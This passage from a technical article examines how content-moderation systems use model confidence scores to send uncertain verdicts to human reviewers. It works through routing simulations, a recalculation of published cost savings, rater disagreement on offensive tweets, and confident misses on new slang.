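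Stronger models also make the benchmarks harder to interpret. To check the labels, Hu had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 judge 150 of the items again. Each agreed with the benchmark on roughly 94% of them, which leaves about six errors per hundred items for a confidence score to find, and some of those may not be errors. On the 25 items from Aegis, the two models agreed with each other far more often than either agreed with the official labels. When a confident verdict contradicts an Aegis label, the model may be overconfident, or other people might have labeled the item differently.

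## Simulated routing to a reviewer who is always right

A confidence score can rank errors well but barely improve the final decisions if people can review only a few items. Researchers measure the combined result of model and reviewers by simulation. They run a model on labelled data, pick the items the system would escalate, and replace the model's verdicts on those items with the dataset's labels. The labels take the place of a human reviewer who never makes a mistake.

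Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues (2021) introduced this test for moderation in *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation*. They used versions of BERT, an older and much smaller kind of language model that scores text instead of writing replies. They trained the models on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, then tested them on other Wikipedia comments and on Civil Comments, which readers had posted on about 50 news sites. The news comments simulate deployment, where topics and slang differ from the training data. About 9.6% of the Wikipedia comments and 2.5% of the news comments are toxic.

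### What each review adds

The accuracy of the whole system follows from three numbers. Let $c$ be the event that the model's verdict is right and $r$ the event that the item goes to the reviewer. The final decision is right if the model was right, or if the model was wrong and the reviewer saw the item. These two cases cannot overlap, so their probabilities add up:

$$P(\text{final decision right}) = P(c) + P(\text{not } c \text{ and } r) = P(c) + P(r)\,P(\text{not } c \mid r)$$

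System accuracy equals model accuracy plus the share of items sent to review times the share of reviewed items that the model got wrong. Kivlichan and colleagues call this second share review efficiency.

Suppose a model is right on 90% of comments, a reviewer checks 10% of all comments, and the model is wrong on 40% of those the reviewer checks. System accuracy is then $0.90 + 0.10 \times 0.40 = 0.94$. Out of 1,000 comments, the model gets 100 wrong and the reviewer corrects 40 of those errors. The other 60 are among the 900 automated verdicts, so the selective risk is 6.7%.

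Sending the reviewer 100 comments chosen at random would catch about 10 errors and raise accuracy to 0.91. Choosing comments by confidence therefore accounts for three of the four percentage points gained, and the fourth comes from having a reviewer who is always right. With a perfect ranking, the reviewer would see all 100 errors and accuracy would rise to 1.00.

Review efficiency is a poor way to compare models, because it is high when a model makes many mistakes. In Hu's tests of general-purpose models, a reviewer who checked the least confident fifth of Llama-3.1-8B's verdicts would have found 59% of them wrong, compared with 39% for Qwen2.5-32B. But after the reviewer's corrections, 65% of all verdicts would have been right with Llama and 94% with Qwen.

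The identity assumes that the reviewer never changes a right verdict to a wrong one. It also assumes that every comment has one correct label, but Yadav warns that routing by confidence can keep contested posts, such as satire and reclaimed slurs, away from reviewers.

### Uncertain comments first, or toxic ones

Kivlichan and colleagues compared two ways of selecting comments for review. The first selects those with the highest toxicity scores, a common practice on platforms. The second selects the most uncertain ones, measured by $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the model's probability that the comment is toxic. This value is largest at $p = 0.5$ and falls to zero as the model becomes certain either way. A comment scored 0.99 is therefore near the front of the queue under the first method but near the back under the second. The simulated reviewer's capacity ranged from 0.1% to 20% of all comments.

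Moving to news comments made the models much worse at recognising toxicity. For the standard BERT model, the AUROC for separating toxic comments from harmless ones fell from 0.973 to 0.780, a drop of 0.19, although the paper's text gives it as about 0.28. Accuracy rose from 92.3% to 96.3%, but only because toxic comments are rarer on the news sites. A program that passed every news comment would have been right 97.5% of the time.

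Kivlichan and colleagues therefore prefer to calculate AUROC for the model and the reviewer together. By this measure, choosing comments by uncertainty worked better than choosing them by toxicity at every review share they tested. On the Wikipedia comments, switching from toxicity to uncertainty helped more than any change to the model. Overall, they report that the switch raised review efficiency by more than 30 percentage points but the system's AUROC by only about 0.01. The area under the precision-recall curve, which gives more weight to the rare toxic comments, rose by about 0.05.

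The identity explains why such a large gain in efficiency has so little effect on the whole system, and why better routing can't make up for a shortage of reviewers. If people review 1% of comments, 30 more points of efficiency add 0.3 points of accuracy.

The advantage of choosing comments by uncertainty also depends on the share that people review. As that share grew, choosing by toxicity began to find more of the model's errors than choosing by uncertainty. On Wikipedia comments, this happened at a review share of about 10% to 15%, although one comparison shows a brief crossing at 2%. On news comments, it happened at about 2% to 5%, depending on the measure and the models compared.

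Kivlichan and colleagues attribute the crossing to the kind of mistakes the models make, since wrong flags are more common than missed toxic comments. In an invented example, a model flags 40 of 1,000 comments, 25 of them wrongly, and misses 5 toxic ones. If the queue is ordered by toxicity, a reviewer with time for 10 comments sees the most confident flags, of which perhaps 2 are wrong, while the 10 most uncertain comments might contain 5 errors. With time for 40 comments, however, a reviewer using the toxicity queue sees every flag and corrects all 25 wrong ones. About half of the first 40 comments in the uncertainty queue are ones the model passed, most of them correctly, so the reviewer might find only 19 errors there. When toxic comments are rarer, the model flags fewer comments, and a reviewer using the toxicity queue reaches the end of the flags sooner.

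Ordering by toxicity also makes sense if only people may remove posts, because every removal then has to pass through the queue. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) reports a simulation of a pipeline that ranks tweets for review by hate score, and found that fully automated moderation would either remove large amounts of harmless content or leave up a substantial share of hate speech. On average, 38% of the tweets in the top 0.5% by hate score were offensive but did not attack a protected group, so a reviewer starting at the top of the queue would still have to distinguish these from hate speech. Kivlichan and colleagues suggest mixing highly toxic and highly uncertain comments for platforms where a person has to approve each removal, but they did not test this.

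Their results also support the distinction between calibration and error ranking. They trained some models with focal loss, which gives less weight to easy comments so that the many harmless ones don't dominate training. On Wikipedia comments, this raised the standard model's expected calibration error from 0.025 to 0.149. But the model became more accurate, and its AUROC for separating wrong verdicts from right ones rose from 0.923 to 0.941. Models trained this way usually performed better together with the reviewer, despite their poor calibration.

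### A second model that predicts mistakes

The formula $p(1-p)$ uses only one signal. A platform that has labelled verdicts can instead train a second model to predict which ones are wrong. Bachar and colleagues did this with nine language models from the GPT, Gemini, Qwen and Llama families. Most of the researchers work at Zefr, a company that checks social media content for advertisers.

Besides yes and no, their pipeline lets the language model answer that evidence is missing or that the policy does not settle the case. Fewer than 5% of the items received either of these two additional answers. For those items, the software asks again and allows only yes or no, because the second model needs a verdict that can be right or wrong. It keeps the original answer as a warning sign. Bachar and colleagues propose sending cases with missing evidence to senior reviewers and using cases the policy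 does not settle to improve it, but their experiments measure only the decision to escalate.

The second model combines three groups of features:

- **Token probabilities.** These include the highest probability, the margin between the two highest, and the entropy, which measures how widely the probability is spread.
- **Verbalized confidence.** As well as a number, the language model gives one of five levels from "very low" to "very high".
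- **The two inconclusive answers.** One feature records whether the model reported missing evidence, and another whether it reported an unclear policy.

Entropy is $H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$. If the model gives 0.80 to one answer and 0.20 to the other, the entropy is 0.72 and the margin is 0.60. At 0.60 and 0.40, the entropy is 0.97 and the margin is 0.20. When only two answers have meaningful probability, the highest probability, the margin and the entropy rank verdicts in the same order. This explains why the three signals performed almost identically when Bachar and colleagues used each one alone. For gpt-4o-mini on text, the AUROC for separating wrong verdicts from right ones was 0.836, 0.836 and 0.834.

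The second model is a ridge regression, which gives each feature a weight and adds up the results. Let $z_i$ be 1 if verdict $i$ was right and 0 if it was wrong, and let $f_i$ be the list of its features. Training chooses the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ that minimise

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(z_i - (w \cdot f_i + b)\bigr)^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

The first part is the average squared error of the prediction. The second penalises large weights, which would otherwise be unstable because many features measure nearly the same thing. A final step converts the sum into a probability that the verdict is right. The researchers then tried thresholds between 0.35 and 0.70 on held-out data and kept the one with the lowest cost.

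### Results on text

The text came from the OpenAI moderation dataset, which has 1,680 texts labelled for several kinds of harm. The researchers treated each pair of a text and a category as a separate item, which left about 900 items for testing. They report results for seven models, leaving out one whose output they could not reliably read and another that needed too much computing power.

The table compares the second model with the best of the three single signals. Bachar and colleagues published the costs. With no review, the cost was $127 for every model.

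| Language model | AUROC: single signal | AUROC: second model | Reviews: single signal | Reviews: second model | Cost: single signal | Cost: second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | 0.836 | 0.935 | 331 | 148 | $132 | $38 |
| gpt-4o | 0.905 | 0.906 | 275 | 151 | $74 | $51 |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 0.911 | 0.917 | 258 | 212 | $69 | $45 |
| gemini-2.5-flash-lite | 0.822 | 0.876 | 315 | 227 | $122 | $77 |
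| gemini-2.0-flash-lite | 0.857 | 0.898 | 248 | 162 | $74 | $41 |
| gemini-2.0-flash-001 | 0.828 | 0.863 | 297 | 238 | $97 | $69 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.900 | 0.921 | 84 | 205 | $98 | $56 |

The second model ranked errors better in every row, but the improvement was large for gpt-4o-mini and close to nothing for gpt-4o. The lower cost for gpt-4o therefore probably comes mostly from a threshold that sent 151 items for review instead of 275. A better threshold on token probability alone might have reduced the cost about as much.

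Bachar and colleagues removed one group of features at a time and retrained the second model to see which groups mattered. For most language models, removing the token probabilities raised costs the most. Removing verbalized confidence raised them by roughly 5% to 15%, so it adds some information even though it is the weaker signal on its own. Removing the two inconclusive answers had a clear effect for gemini-2.5-flash-lite and gemini-2.0-flash-lite. The researchers also asked the models to reason before answering, but this inflated the models' confidence and made it less well calibrated, so the reported results use direct answers.

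Errors may be easier to find in the test data than in practice. Bachar and colleagues discarded many correct verdicts to make errors a larger share of the data, apparently before they set the test items aside. One of their methods removes correct verdicts whose features closely resemble those of a wrong one. Those are the correct verdicts that a score is most likely to flag for review by mistake.

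### Recounting the savings

The biggest published saving is for gpt-4o-mini, from $132 with the best single signal to $38 with the second model. These figures come from a formula that does not measure spending. Let $m$ be the cost of a missed error and $v$ the cost of a review. The published cost is

$$C = m \times \text{missed errors} + (v - m) \times \text{caught errors} + v \times \text{right verdicts reviewed}$$

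For each caught error, the formula adds the cost of a review but also subtracts $m$, the loss that the review avoided. This counts the benefit twice, because the formula already leaves caught errors out of the missed errors. The $127 for trusting every verdict is $m$ times the number of errors, with no such credit, so it isn't comparable to the $38.

A fair comparison would count only the money spent on reviews and the losses from missed errors. Bachar and colleagues don't report that total, so the calculation below is a new one based on their published figures. They set the cost of a review at 0.64 of the cost of an error. If $E$ is the number of errors in the test set and $k$ the number caught, their formula for gpt-4o-mini becomes

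$$38 = m(E - k) - mk + 148v$$

Since $mE = 127$, this gives

$$k = \frac{127 + 148v - 38}{2m}$$

The only missing figure is $E$. The conference version of the paper gives 135 errors, while the extended version by Bachar and colleagues gives 150.

| Step | With 135 errors | With 150 errors |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a missed error: $127 divided by all errors | $0.94 | $0.85 |
| Cost of a review: 0.64 of that | $0.60 | $0.54 |
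| Errors caught | 95 | 100 |
| Errors missed | 40 | 50 |
| Cost of 148 reviews | $89.1 | $80.2 |
| Cost of missed errors | $37.6 | $42.3 |
| Total | $126.7 | $122.5 |

Routing therefore costs about $123 or $127, depending on the error count, compared with $127 for trusting every verdict. The count of 135 errors is more plausible, because each error would then cost 94 cents, almost the same as in the researchers' test on videos, where 45 errors cost $42. With that count, routing saves practically nothing. The published F1 scores suggest that the second model caught about 100 of the 135 errors, which would make the total about $122, still only a small saving.

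By the same calculation, the second model still costs about 44% less than the single signal, though the published figure is 71%. With 135 errors, the single signal costs about $229 because it takes 331 reviews to catch 103 of them. The second model catches 95 with fewer than half as many reviews.

For each of the other six language models, routing with the second model costs more than trusting every verdict. It would cost between $133 and $170 if there were 135 errors. For Qwen3-14B, it also costs more than routing with a single signal ($153 compared with $138), because it sends more than twice as many items for review.

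Review saves so little here because it is expensive compared with an error. When a review costs 0.64 times as much as an error, reviewing a batch of verdicts lowers the total cost only if more than 64% of them are wrong. For gpt-4o-mini, 95 of the 148 reviewed verdicts (64%) were wrong. Under the cost-threshold rule, the software should escalate a verdict only if its chance of being wrong is above 64%. But automatically reversing a yes-or-no verdict that is this likely to be wrong would cost less than having a person review it, so a system with well-calibrated scores would not need reviewers at this cost.

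Bachar and colleagues estimated the cost of an error from the customers one company would lose because of it, and did not count harm to the people who see a threat or lose a harmless post. If an error cost as much as ten reviews, trusting every verdict in the gpt-4o-mini test would cost the equivalent of 1,350 reviews, compared with 548 for routing with the second model and 651 for routing with the single signal. At twenty reviews per error, the second model would cost 948 and the single signal 971, because the eight additional errors the single signal catches would save almost as much as its additional reviews cost. These figures keep the thresholds fixed, but a platform with such costs would review more items.

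Bachar and colleagues say their conclusions hold for cost ratios from 0.4 to 0.9, but the supporting table in the extended version contains a mistake. For gpt-4o-mini, it lists relative costs of 78 at a ratio of 0.4, 38 at 0.64 and 178 at 0.9. Their formula is linear in the cost ratio when the threshold is fixed, so the middle value should be 126. The 38 appears to be the dollar figure from the main results.

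### Results on video

The second dataset has 1,500 short videos in 12 languages. The categories are death, injury and military conflict; drugs, alcohol and tobacco; and content for children. All nine language models received either the video or selected frames, along with its thumbnail, transcript and accompanying text. Each test set had about 300 videos and only 45 errors, so a few verdicts could noticeably change the results.

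The second model ranked errors better than the best single signal for only three of the nine models. AUROC rose from 0.840 to 0.887 for gpt-4o-mini, and it also rose for the two Gemini 2.0 models. It fell for the other six, mostly by less than one point, but gemini-2.5-flash-lite dropped from 0.752 to 0.683.

The published cost for gemini-2.5-flash-lite nevertheless fell from $51 to $40. Bachar and colleagues suggest that the second model uses signs of uncertainty specific to video, such as unclear images, but this is hard to reconcile with the fact that it ranked errors worse. A simpler explanation is that it sent only 20 videos for review instead of 90, and most reviews in this test cost more than they saved. If only actual spending counts, routing with the second model cost at least as much as trusting every verdict for all nine models.

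For the two Qwen models and Llama, the cost table lists identical costs and numbers of reviews for the second model and for the margin between the two highest probabilities. The F1 scores of these two methods differ, so at least some of these figures were probably copied by mistake. The other single signals have about the same costs for Qwen and Llama, so there is still no sign of a clear saving from the second model.

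The weaker results may be partly because the second model had only about 800 videos to learn from, compared with about 3,500 text items. It also needs labelled verdicts for each language model and each kind of content. Bachar and colleagues always trained and tested it on the same kind of data, so their results do not show whether it would work on videos after training on text, or on next year's posts after training on this year's.

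*CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) tested that kind of transfer by training predictors of guard models' errors on 12 datasets and applying them to a thirteenth. The predictors usually still ranked errors better than chance, but even the best had an average ECE of 0.206. The evidence for content moderation is limited because only 920 of the 46,505 items came from datasets of harmful requests, and most of the others concerned attempts to manipulate AI systems.

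## Model uncertainty and disagreement among human raters

The simulations gave every post one correct label, and the simulated reviewer always chose it. In much of the underlying data, that label is the result of a vote, because people following the same instructions label the same post differently. Routing by confidence will send these disputed posts to reviewers only if models are less confident about them. Otherwise, the posts will be decided automatically and the disagreement will go unnoticed.

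### Tweets sorted by agreement

*Agreeing to Disagree* (Leonardelli, Menini and colleagues, 2021) introduced a dataset, called MD-Agreement in later papers, for studying such posts. It contains 10,753 English tweets from 2020 about Covid-19, the US election and Black Lives Matter. Five Americans, recruited through a website for small paid tasks, labelled each tweet as offensive or not. To keep out careless work, the researchers included a tweet with a known answer in every batch and removed workers who got fewer than 70% of these right.

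The raters were unanimous on 42% of the tweets and split 4–1 on 29% and 3–2 on 28%. These shares exaggerate how often people disagree, because the researchers had used five classifiers to pick extra tweets that looked offensive or borderline. They also estimated the shares for all 400,000 tweets they had collected, and the last two columns below are derived from those estimates.

| Raters' split | All tweets | Majority says not offensive | Majority says offensive |
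|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 68.5% | 74% | 30% |
| 4–1 | 19.1% | 18% | 31% |
| 3–2 | 12.4% | 9% | 39% |

Raters therefore disagree most about the posts that a platform might remove. If a platform removed every tweet that most raters found offensive, raters would have split 3–2 on about four in ten of the removed tweets.

Leonardelli and colleagues read the tweets on which raters had split 3–2 to see why they disagreed. Many of the tweets needed context, such as an earlier tweet that a pronoun referred to. Others expressed anger at nobody in particular ("Amen! Enough of this crap!") or asked rhetorical questions. The votes were still not random, since a classifier trained on 900 of these tweets reached an F1 score of 0.639 with the raters' majority labels and 0.505 with random labels.

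### Confidence in older classifiers

The five classifiers used to select the tweets also labeled each one, so their agreement can be compared with the raters'. The raters split 3–2 on only 8% of the tweets that all five classifiers labeled "not offensive", compared with 34% of those on which the classifiers split 3–2 and 33% of those that all five labeled "offensive". Agreement among these classifiers was therefore a sign of agreement among the raters only when the classifiers labeled a tweet "not offensive".

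In *Don't Blame the Data, Blame the Model*, Anand, Mokhberian and colleagues (2024) trained RoBERTa, another older model that scores text, on the majority labels from MD-Agreement and two other datasets of offensive posts. The correlation between the model's confidence and the share of raters who chose the majority label was 0.44 for MD-Agreement and 0.37 and 0.45 for the other two.

A platform could not use this kind of confidence for routing. It is the probability the model gave the majority label, averaged over five passes through the training data. If the majority calls a tweet offensive and the model gives "not offensive" a probability of 0.95, the tweet's confidence is 0.05 by this measure, but routing software would use 0.95. Low values on disputed tweets can therefore mean that the model was wrong about them rather than unsure.

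*Your Model is Overconfident, and Other Lies We Tell Ourselves* (Mickus, Sinha and Vázquez, 2025) compared 29 models on three datasets. It found that confidence and rater disagreement were correlated, but neither linearly nor monotonically, so lower confidence doesn't always mean a more disputed text.

### Twelve language models on the same tweets

Lu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Is LLM an Overconfident Judge?*, tested twelve language models on MD-Agreement: six closed models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5) and six open models from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Mixtral families. The table shows how often the models' verdicts matched the majority of raters. The first row is calculated from the vote split. For example, on a 3–2 tweet, three of the five raters agree with the majority.

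| Judge | 5–0 tweets | 4–1 tweets | 3–2 tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of the five raters, picked at random | 100% | 80% | 60% |
| GPT-4o | 94.0% | 80.7% | 59.9% |
| Closed models, average | 88.3% | 71.9% | 57.4% |
| Open models, average | 86.1% | 69.2% | 56.4% |

Lu, Ma and colleagues conclude that language models struggle with ambiguous tweets. However, on tweets that divided the raters, GPT-4o agreed with the majority about as often as the raters themselves did. This comparison slightly favors the raters, because their own votes helped form the majority. GPT-4o fell short most clearly on tweets on which the raters were unanimous, where it was wrong 6% of the time and the average model was wrong about one time in eight.

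The models also leaned towards labelling tweets offensive. When a 3–2 majority of raters said a tweet was not offensive, the models matched the majority only 45.8% of the time on average.

The researchers measured confidence with a form of sampling agreement. They collected five answers from each model, at sampling temperatures of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words, and at 0 the model always gives its most likely answer. The researchers then compared the share of "offensive" answers with the share of raters who chose "offensive", and averaged the squared differences. If all five of a model's answers are "offensive" and three of the five raters agree, the squared difference is $(1 - 0.6)^2 = 0.16$.

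They report this error for eleven of the models. The first row below, added for comparison, gives the error for a program that scores every tweet 0.5.

| Source of the score | 5–0 tweets | 4–1 tweets | 3–2 tweets | All tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.090 | 0.010 | 0.135 |
| GPT-4o | 0.051 | 0.127 | 0.193 | 0.114 |
| Closed models, average | 0.116 | 0.196 | 0.220 | 0.169 |
| Open models, average | 0.129 | 0.209 | 0.229 | 0.181 |

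Only GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 matched the votes better overall than a constant prediction of 0.5 would have. On tweets where the raters split 3–2, GPT-4o's error was 0.193. If it had given the same answer all five times for each tweet, with the same accuracy, its error would have been 0.240, so its answers reflected only a little of the uncertainty that the raters' votes would justify.

The test itself accounts for some of this overconfidence, because low temperatures make answers more uniform. A model that gives "offensive" a probability of 0.60, exactly the raters' share, will output "offensive" every time at temperature 0, about 84% of the time at 0.25, and 60% of the time only at temperature 1. Its expected score, averaged over the five settings, is 0.75. Including chance variation between answers, this ideal model would have an error of about 0.056 on the 3–2 tweets. GPT-4o's error was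 more than three times as high, so the test doesn't explain all of its overconfidence, at least for sampled answers.

### Disputed examples in the prompt

Lu, Ma and colleagues also tested whether labelled examples would help. They gave GPT-4o one offensive and one harmless tweet from each of one or more levels of rater agreement. Without examples, it classified 80.1% of the test tweets correctly. A pair of tweets on which raters had split 3–2 raised this to 81.2%, and adding a unanimous pair raised it to 83.9%. Adding a 4–1 pair instead of the unanimous one gave only 82.1%, so the number of examples does not fully explain the improvement.

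The examples did not teach the model to be less confident about disputed tweets. On tweets that split the raters 3–2, accuracy rose from 60.9% to as much as 63.9%, but every combination of examples also increased the error against the raters' votes, from 0.192 to between 0.198 and 0.211. Lu, Ma and colleagues conclude that learning from disputed tweets improves both accuracy and alignment with human judgment, but for the most disputed tweets, these results support only the claim about accuracy.

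All twelve models are from 2024 or earlier, but newer training methods may not help. *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreements?* reports that language models predict disagreement poorly, and that training them to reason makes them worse at it, even though such training generally improves their performance. That fits the earlier finding that written reasoning pushes the probability of a verdict towards 0 or 1.

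### A 3–2 vote and a score of 0.60

Suppose three of five raters call a post offensive, and a model gives "offensive" a probability of 0.60. That probability exactly matches the share of raters who chose the label, but scoring the model against only the majority label would treat its output as a correct prediction made with low confidence.

The difference affects calibration tests. For example, two models might both choose the majority side on every one of 100 posts with 3–2 votes, one with a confidence of 0.60 and the other with 0.99.

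| | Model at 0.60 | Model at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts that match the majority | 100% | 100% |
| ECE against the majority label | 0.40 | 0.01 |
| ECE against individual votes | 0 | 0.39 |
| Posts escalated at a threshold of 0.80 | 100 | 0 |

A test that uses majority labels would favour the model whose confidence scores don't reflect the disagreement, because that model is good at predicting the majority vote. The other model is good at predicting how any one rater voted. A platform has to choose which of these two predictions its confidence scores should express before it can say whether a model is overconfident.

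Five votes are also a small sample. If 60% of all possible raters would call a post offensive, most of a new panel of five would call it not offensive 32% of the time. Even a model that exactly matched the wider public would therefore often appear wrong.

### Training a model to match the votes

Lu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis*, train models to predict human raters' votes. Their method, DPUA, makes a model write a verdict, a short rationale that must mention why readers might disagree, and a confidence between 0.5 and 1.

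Training begins with supervised fine-tuning on examples that include all three parts. If $C$ is the share of raters on the majority side, the loss for each example is

$$(C - 0.4)\,L_{\text{verdict}} + 0.1\,(1.1 - C)\,L_{\text{rationale}} + L_{\text{confidence}}$$

where each $L$ measures how poorly the model reproduces that part. The verdict has a weight of 0.6 for a unanimous post but only 0.2 for a 3–2 post. The rationale's weight rises from 0.01 to 0.05, so the model learns its verdicts mainly from clear posts and its explanations of disagreement mainly from disputed ones.

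In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each post, and training favours those with higher rewards. Part of the reward comes from another language model, which grades the rationale. The rest is one minus the gap between the model's probability of "offensive" and the share of raters who chose that label. If three of five raters say "offensive", an answer of "offensive" with 0.75 confidence has a gap of 0.15 and receives 0.85 for this part of the reward. An answer of "not offensive" with 0.95 confidence implies a 0.05 probability of "offensive", so it has a gap of 0.55 and receives 0.45.

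The table shows results for Qwen3-8B on the MD-Agreement test tweets.

| Training | Accuracy | Average gap from the votes | Correlation with the votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5% | 0.269 | 0.58 |
| Fine-tuning on majority labels | 81.7% | 0.196 | 0.63 |
| Fine-tuning with rationales and confidence | 80.4% | 0.173 | 0.67 |
| DPUA | 83.6% | 0.160 | 0.75 |

DPUA had the best result in every column, and it also did so with Llama-3.1-8B. However, ordinary fine-tuning on majority labels produced most of the reduction in the gap. The average gap is a weak test of a model's uncertainty, because a model that always chose the majority side with 100% confidence would have a gap of about 0.17. Plots of the scores are better evidence, since they show that DPUA gave more intermediate values than ordinary fine-tuning.

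The skill did not transfer well. When the model was trained on sarcasm and tested on the tweets, its correlation with the votes was 0.53, lower than for the untrained model. When trained on positive and negative emotions, it reached only 0.60. To use this method, a platform would probably have to collect several ratings per post for its own kind of content.

### Ambiguity and missing knowledge

In one test tweet, the writer asks why a mayor looks "like a Soy version of Justin Trudeau". Three of the five raters labelled the tweet offensive. Before DPUA training, Qwen3 classified it as normal with 0.95 confidence, because it interpreted "Soy version" as a possible reference to a youthful appearance. After the training, it classified the tweet as offensive with 0.75 confidence. In its rationale, the model described "soy" as an insult to a man's masculinity but added that some readers might see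 the tweet as humour.

The untrained model had not learned the insult, but this did not lower its confidence. Researchers call uncertainty that comes from a lack of knowledge epistemic, and better training or a better-informed judge can reduce it. The raters' split may reflect aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from ambiguity in the item itself and remains even if everyone knows what the words mean.

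A single score cannot separate the two. A model could give 0.60 to a post that divides people, or to a post in slang that all five raters understand and the model doesn't. A standard remedy is to compare several models. With $p_k$ for the probability from model $k$, $\bar{p}$ for the average of $K$ models, and $H$ for entropy, the measure of uncertainty used earlier,

$$\underbrace{H(\bar{p})}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} H(p_k)}_{\text{ambiguity}} + \underbrace{\text{remainder}}_{\text{lack of knowledge}}$$

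If five models all give a probability of 0.60, the total uncertainty is 0.97 bits and the remainder is zero, so the formula attributes all the uncertainty to the post. If three models give 0.95 and two give 0.075, the average probability and the total are unchanged. But each model's probability is close to 0 or 1, so the average entropy is only 0.33 bits, and the formula attributes the other 0.65 bits to a lack of knowledge.

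Recent evidence casts doubt on that interpretation. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, had 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, label 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. The three researchers labelled the same texts independently. They measured disagreement between the models as $2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of models that labelled the text "yes". This is 0 when all the models agree and 0.5 when they split evenly.

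| | Texts on which people agreed | Texts on which people split |
|---|---|---|
| Seven studies with higher human agreement | 0.075 | 0.250 |
| Seven studies with lower human agreement | 0.085 | 0.239 |

For comparison, two dissenting models out of 13 would give 0.26, and one would give 0.14. The models also disagreed with people mostly on texts that people disagreed about among themselves. In the studies with higher human agreement, the models matched one researcher's label 89% of the time when the other two agreed, and 66% when those two disagreed.

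Models can therefore disagree because a text is ambiguous and each model's output reflects a different reading. The formula would count this disagreement as a lack of knowledge. Disagreement between models still helps identify disputed texts, even if it doesn't explain why they are disputed. The texts studied were political documents, not posts up for removal, but the same problem could arise with any text that has two reasonable readings.

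The labelling instructions can also cause some of the disagreement. For one of the 14 studies, Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the rules with clearer definitions and guidance for mixed cases. Agreement among the three researchers rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Most of the recent models also agreed more with the researchers, but two small older models did worse with the longer rules.

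Ambiguity doesn't explain every difference between models. Reiter and colleagues found that, given the same definitions, GPT-5.4 labelled 18.6% of their tweets as hate speech and GPT-4o-mini labelled 39.8%. Changing the form of the task also affected models more than people. Across versions, the share of tweets labelled as a violation had a standard deviation of 5.6 to 5.7 percentage points for models and 2.7 to 3.3 for people.

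What a reviewer can do about an uncertain verdict depends on its cause.

| Why the verdict is uncertain | What could resolve it |
|---|---|
| The model doesn't know a slang term | A reviewer who knows it |
| The post depends on an earlier message | A reviewer who can see the conversation |
| The policy doesn't cover the case | A clearer policy |
| Readers understand the post but disagree about whether it is acceptable | Nothing, although a reviewer can still make a decision |

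Bachar and colleagues try to identify the two middle cases with answer codes for missing evidence and unclear policy. The other two cases can both come with a high confidence score, as the tweet about the mayor shows.

### Whether disputed posts should go to a reviewer

The tweets on which raters split 3–2 make up 28% of MD-Agreement but account for 58% of the verdicts on which GPT-4o differed from the majority. Sending them all to human reviewers would take a lot of work and barely change accuracy, because a reviewer who judged like one of the five raters would match the majority on 60% of these tweets, and GPT-4o already matches it on 59.9%.

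Such a reviewer would also be no better than GPT-4o on the 4–1 tweets. Review would help only on the unanimous tweets, where it would raise accuracy from 94% to nearly 100%. A system that learns to defer would therefore leave the disputed tweets to the model and try to send reviewers the clearly violating or clearly harmless tweets that the model had misclassified.

Adding reviewers only slowly improves the odds that a decision matches majority opinion. If 60% of people would call a post offensive, a single reviewer will agree with them 60% of the time, and a three-person panel deciding by majority vote will agree with them 65% of the time. To reach 90%, a platform would need about 40 reviewers per post.

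The outcome can also depend on who the reviewer is. Weerasooriya, Zampieri and colleagues (2023), in *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers*, collected ratings of 2,310 comments on US news videos from Democrats, Republicans and independents. Agreement between groups was highest for Democrats and independents, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.43, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Raters were also poor at predicting what people with other political views would find offensive, so reviewers can't easily correct for their own bias by imagining how others would rate a comment.

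The reply is that a reviewer has the authority to settle the case, as in Yadav's cost model, and doesn't just add another vote. On this view, a person whose post is removed is owed a decision by someone who has looked at the context, can give a reason and is answerable for a mistake. Agreement with a 3–2 majority of raters would be the wrong test of that decision, because the two who dissented weren't mistaken about a fact.

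This argument is persuasive only if the reviewer has the time and information to do those things. Someone who sees a post without its thread and chooses "remove" after a few seconds adds little more than another vote. The number of disputed posts also makes careful review difficult. If 12.4% of posts were as disputed as the 3–2 tweets, Facebook's figure of four million posts per reviewer each month would mean about 500,000 disputed posts per reviewer each month. Political tweets are probably more contentious than most posts, but even a tenth of that number would be far too many to review carefully.

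A platform could instead carefully review a small sample of disputed posts and use the rulings to clarify its policy. The rewritten rules in the political science study suggest that this could settle many similar cases at once. A confidence threshold would miss many disputed posts, so the platform would need another way to find them, such as checking where several models disagree.

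## Confidence on new slang and new kinds of harm

A model can classify a post as harmless when anyone who knows the slang would see an insult. "Is it acoustic" can be a question about a guitar, but young people also use it as a jibe that plays on the word "autistic". A model that has learned only the musical sense might give the post a 2% probability of breaking the policy. Its confidence in "harmless" is then 98%, and the software publishes the post without review.

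### How a confident miss happens

A model's probabilities reflect how people used words in its training data. Suppose that 1% of the posts containing a certain word were insults when the developer collected the data, and 30% are insults now. If nothing else in a post indicates an insult, the model will still put the chance of a violation at about 1%, a score that was well calibrated when the data was collected but is now far too low. The software in the earlier example keeps every post that scores below 5%, so it would keep all of these posts, including the 30% that are insults.

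The other confidence signals would probably fail too. A model that knows only a term's harmless sense will tend to answer "harmless" each time the question is repeated, and to report high certainty when asked. Models trained on text from the same years may all miss the insult, so comparing their answers wouldn't reliably catch it either.

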